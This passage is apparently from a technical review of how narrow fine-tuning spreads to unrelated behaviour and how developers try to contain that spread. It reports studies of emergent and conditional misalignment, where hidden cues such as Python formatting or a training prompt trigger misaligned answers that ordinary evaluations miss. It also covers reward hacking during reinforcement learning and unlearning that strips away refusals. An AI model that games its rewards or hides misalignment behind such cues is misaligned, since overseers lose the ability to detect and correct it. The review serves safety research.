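Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activity on text that has nothing to do with the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to see this. The researchers ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activity:

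δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They then translated δ into the tokens it most resembled. In a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding δ to the model's activity while it answered unrelated questions produced text much like the training data. For instance, when asked for a joke about a barista, the model gave advice about high-growth stocks.

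The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general topic or purpose for 91% of them with five questions per model. An agent without the clues identified 39%, even with 50 questions per model.

One explanation is that the training examples all have something in common, so the model can reduce its error by constantly representing what they share. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse. In two of the three models tested, predictions of web text improved, so the constant signal had been interfering with predictions of unrelated text. In the third, the effect on web text was no clearer than when they made the same replacement along comparison directions.

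Adding ordinary web text to the training data weakened the traces. Even one web page for every ten training documents weakened them clearly, but it also made a small Llama model learn the false facts the researchers were trying to teach less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

This is a problem for research that uses narrow fine-tuning to model how AI systems normally go wrong. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a post by safety researchers, gives several reasons for caution. Training on one kind of example leaves most behaviour outside the objective, so nothing corrects side effects that a broader dataset would penalise. It can also make the topic of those examples unusually prominent, and what the model learns may be less robust to changes in context.

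The post also gives reasons to take narrow fine-tuning experiments seriously. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow datasets, so the experiments apply to a real product. The later stages of training at leading developers are also much narrower than training on internet text, though still broader than most experiments. To check whether a particular side effect would occur in practice, a developer can include the same data in a broad mixture and see whether the effect persists.

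### Unlearning one kind of refusal

Containment is difficult even when the training data contains no harmful answers. A developer might want a medical chatbot, for example, to answer questions that other models refuse. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried to remove a single kind of refusal by unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain outputs. Their objective was

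L = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])

Here y is a refusal that the model originally gave to prompt x, π and π₀ are the model's probabilities now and before training, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the refusal becomes less likely, but it has no term for what the model should answer instead.

The refusal rates for Mistral-7B were:

| Subject of the request | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned, with retained examples |
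|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 41% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 18% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

Unlearning safety refusals also removed most refusals about cybersecurity and bias, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only about one percentage point. For the last column, the researchers added examples of refusals on the other subjects, along with harmless examples. Refusals about cybersecurity recovered completely, but those about bias recovered less than a third of what they had lost.

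Overlap in the original model gave some indication of where a change would spread. In an early layer, the direction for cybersecurity most resembled activity on safety prompts, while the direction for safety resembled activity on all the other subjects. This matches where the refusals disappeared, but the comparison covers only two interventions.

The paper calls the result emergent misalignment, but it measured only refusals. A model can comply with harmful requests without being broadly malicious, so a loss of refusals is better understood as a failure to contain the change than as evidence of malice.

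### Mixing in other data

Spillover depends on the error for the training example and on gradient overlap. To try to contain it, developers can add examples of the behaviour they want to protect, so that errors there produce their own corrections. They can also use projection to remove the overlap between the gradients, routing to restrict which weights can change, or inoculation prompting to reduce the starting error.

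Kaczér's group tested several defences on Qwen2.5-7B with bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. One was to add 5% of ordinary chat examples, either at random or chosen by the score

s = (L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε)

L_good is an aligned model's loss on the example, L_bad is the average loss of models that are already misaligned, and ε is a small constant. A high score means the aligned model's loss on the answer is much lower than the misaligned models' average. None of the misaligned models was trained on the dataset being tested.

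They also tried a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities for the training examples, known as a KL penalty. Another method, persona steering, added an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training and removed it afterwards, so that the weights did not need to supply it. These are the averages over the four datasets, with one run for each:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
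|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Random chat examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected chat examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |

The middle column shows whether the model still learned the narrow lesson, which was to give bad medical advice. A method contains the change only if the model learns this lesson and the lesson doesn't spread. By this standard, the selected chat examples did best.

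But the low rate on general questions can be misleading. Suppose a network has one feature that is always active and another that is active only for code. An ordinary question has the features (1, 0) and a coding question has (1, 1). If training on code alone raises the output for "harmful answer" by 1 on coding questions, gradient descent changes the weights by (0.5, 0.5), and the output on ordinary questions rises by 0.5.

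If the training data also includes ordinary questions with harmless answers, the weights change by (0, 1) instead. The network learns to be harmful only when a question looks like code. Ordinary questions are therefore safe, but a question about marriage that looks like code still gets the full increase of 1.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this pattern in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They mixed insecure code with ordinary chat examples and asked the usual open-ended questions, with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string:

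| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The subject of a prompt can also be a cue. In another dataset, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After training on this dataset, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

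Mixing still reduces the harm, since training on insecure code alone produced misaligned answers 65% of the time when the questions resembled code. Training on ordinary chat examples after the insecure code worked better in this test. With 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o's rate in Python format fell to 0.41%, still several times the rate without the cue. In each case, a developer who did not know what was wrong with the training data would be unlikely to guess the cue.

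### Projecting and routing gradients

Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would affect a protected example. If g is the gradient for the new example and p is the gradient for the protected one, the update follows

g − (g · p / ‖p‖²) p

In the example with blue squares and circles, g = (1, 1, 0) and p = (1, 0, 1), so the update follows (0.5, 1, −0.5). This is the same direction as the change produced by training on both examples, and it leaves the blue circle's output unchanged. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes gradient projection for safety training, so that a model loses fewer of its other abilities as it learns to be safe.

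Each protected example leaves fewer ways to change the weights. Suppose the developer also wants to protect squares that aren't blue, with the features (0, 1, 0). The only remaining way to raise the blue square's output by 1 is to change the weights by (1, 0, −1). This change is twice as long as the smallest unrestricted one, and it lowers the output for circles that aren't blue by 1, compared with 1/3 before. Projection also protects only what the developer lists, and gradients can change direction during training until they overlap again.

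A related method, concept ablation, removes directions for an unwanted concept from the model's activity, rather than from its gradients, throughout training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested it in nine settings where the model learned a wanted and an unwanted trait from the same training data. On average, it gave a worse balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than the best alternatives. In the study of readable traces, concept ablation also did little to remove the traces.

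Gradient routing lets a developer choose in advance where a network will store what it learns. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues describe how the developer gives each kind of data a mask that controls which weights it can update. A developer could send everything about a dangerous subject to one region and then delete that region. Cloud and colleagues report that the method still localised abilities when they applied masks to only a limited part of the relevant data.

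Masking alone doesn't prevent spillover, because other inputs may use the same weights. If training on the blue square updates only the "square" weight, the blue circle's output doesn't change, but every other square's output rises by 1. To contain the change, the developer has to choose a set of weights that other behaviours don't depend on, or train the network from the start so that such a set exists.

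### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means requesting the unwanted behaviour during training and then removing the request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once they removed the instruction.

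The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the training data included the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. The method also worked for data that taught reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and for data about unpopular tastes.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change everywhere. This fits the spillover theorem of Awasthi and colleagues. If the prompt halves the errors before fine-tuning and changes nothing else, the guaranteed spillover falls to a quarter of its original size. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) also found that the more strongly a prompt elicits the bad behaviour before training, the less of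 it remains afterwards.

Whether a prompt works depends on its meaning. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked, while a similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no effect. In another test, a prompt that relied on an invented association worked only after the researchers taught the model that association.

The method has drawbacks. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning to write in capital letters. In Kaczér's tests on a small model, the "evil" prompt removed only about 40% of the misalignment. The method also depends on the model following the prompt, so it works poorly for behaviour that the model refuses to show or can't yet produce.

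The unwanted behaviour can also return when the training prompt is present. Dubiński's group trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which a few answers matched details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of those examples. They then trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never gave that name without a system prompt, but did so almost every time with the training instruction. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often led them to give the name.

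A harmless reason for the behaviour can also act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Betley's educational version of the insecure code. The model seemed aligned on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. The rate in GPT-4o was 0.3%. The apparent intent behind the code still matters, but in some models a harmless intent hides part of the spread instead of preventing it.

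### Reward hacking in production training

The most practical test of inoculation so far comes from Anthropic. As Dubiński's group summarise it, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's high-scoring attempts at a task. The models became misaligned in other situations. Telling them during training that such hacks were acceptable cut this misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude.

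Ordinary safety training was less reliable. It removed misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained when the model acted as an agent. Dubiński's group found the same pattern after mixing and later training, in a less realistic setting.

Dubiński and colleagues consider why inoculation worked better in reinforcement learning than in many of their own tests. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote with the inoculation prompt in place. They imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers. Misalignment under the training prompt was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when the model was trained on another model's answers. Including written reasoning also helped, lowering the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%, though training on answers with the reasoning removed also lowered it, to 6.3%.

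The comparison is indirect, since Dubiński's group did not use reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid's evaluations also left out the training prompt, so the 75 to 90% reduction doesn't measure what would happen if a similar instruction appeared later. Reinforcement learning adds another risk, because permission to hack can lead the model to try more hacks during training.

Riché and colleagues used a small LoRA, called an inoculation adapter, instead of a prompt. They trained it on the unwanted behaviour alone, then kept it attached and frozen while a second LoRA learned the task. After training, they removed the adapter. This worked for hate speech that a model refused to produce on request, and it left fewer accidental cues than inoculation prompting.

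### What containment gives up

Methods that limit spread can also prevent useful learning. Kaczér's group gave a model algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30 to 38% of these problems, but with the KL penalty it solved at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, so how much the penalty impairs learning depends on how far the task departs from what the model already does.

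Persona steering had a different weakness, in that it stopped a small model from improving at school mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" direction added during training, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the strength of the steering. Inoculation prompting and adding chat examples did not reduce the gain.

Tests of containment can miss such drawbacks if they measure only harmful spread, because a method that stops all generalisation will look excellent at preventing emergent misalignment. Riché's group therefore used pairs of traits that both spread, and found that methods which suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often kept less of the wanted one. Their plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait the most. A version that could adjust the strength of both LoRAs kept more of the wanted trait, but also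 left more of the unwanted one and more accidental cues. The differences between the best methods were uncertain because results varied widely across the nine settings.

A developer could lose gains like the one in Krishna's models, where training on code nearly doubled accuracy on school mathematics even though the training data contained no mathematics course. In one of Riché's settings, the training answers were in French enciphered by shifting every letter according to a rule, so the model never saw an ordinary French word. With an inoculation adapter for the cipher, it still learned to answer in ordinary French.
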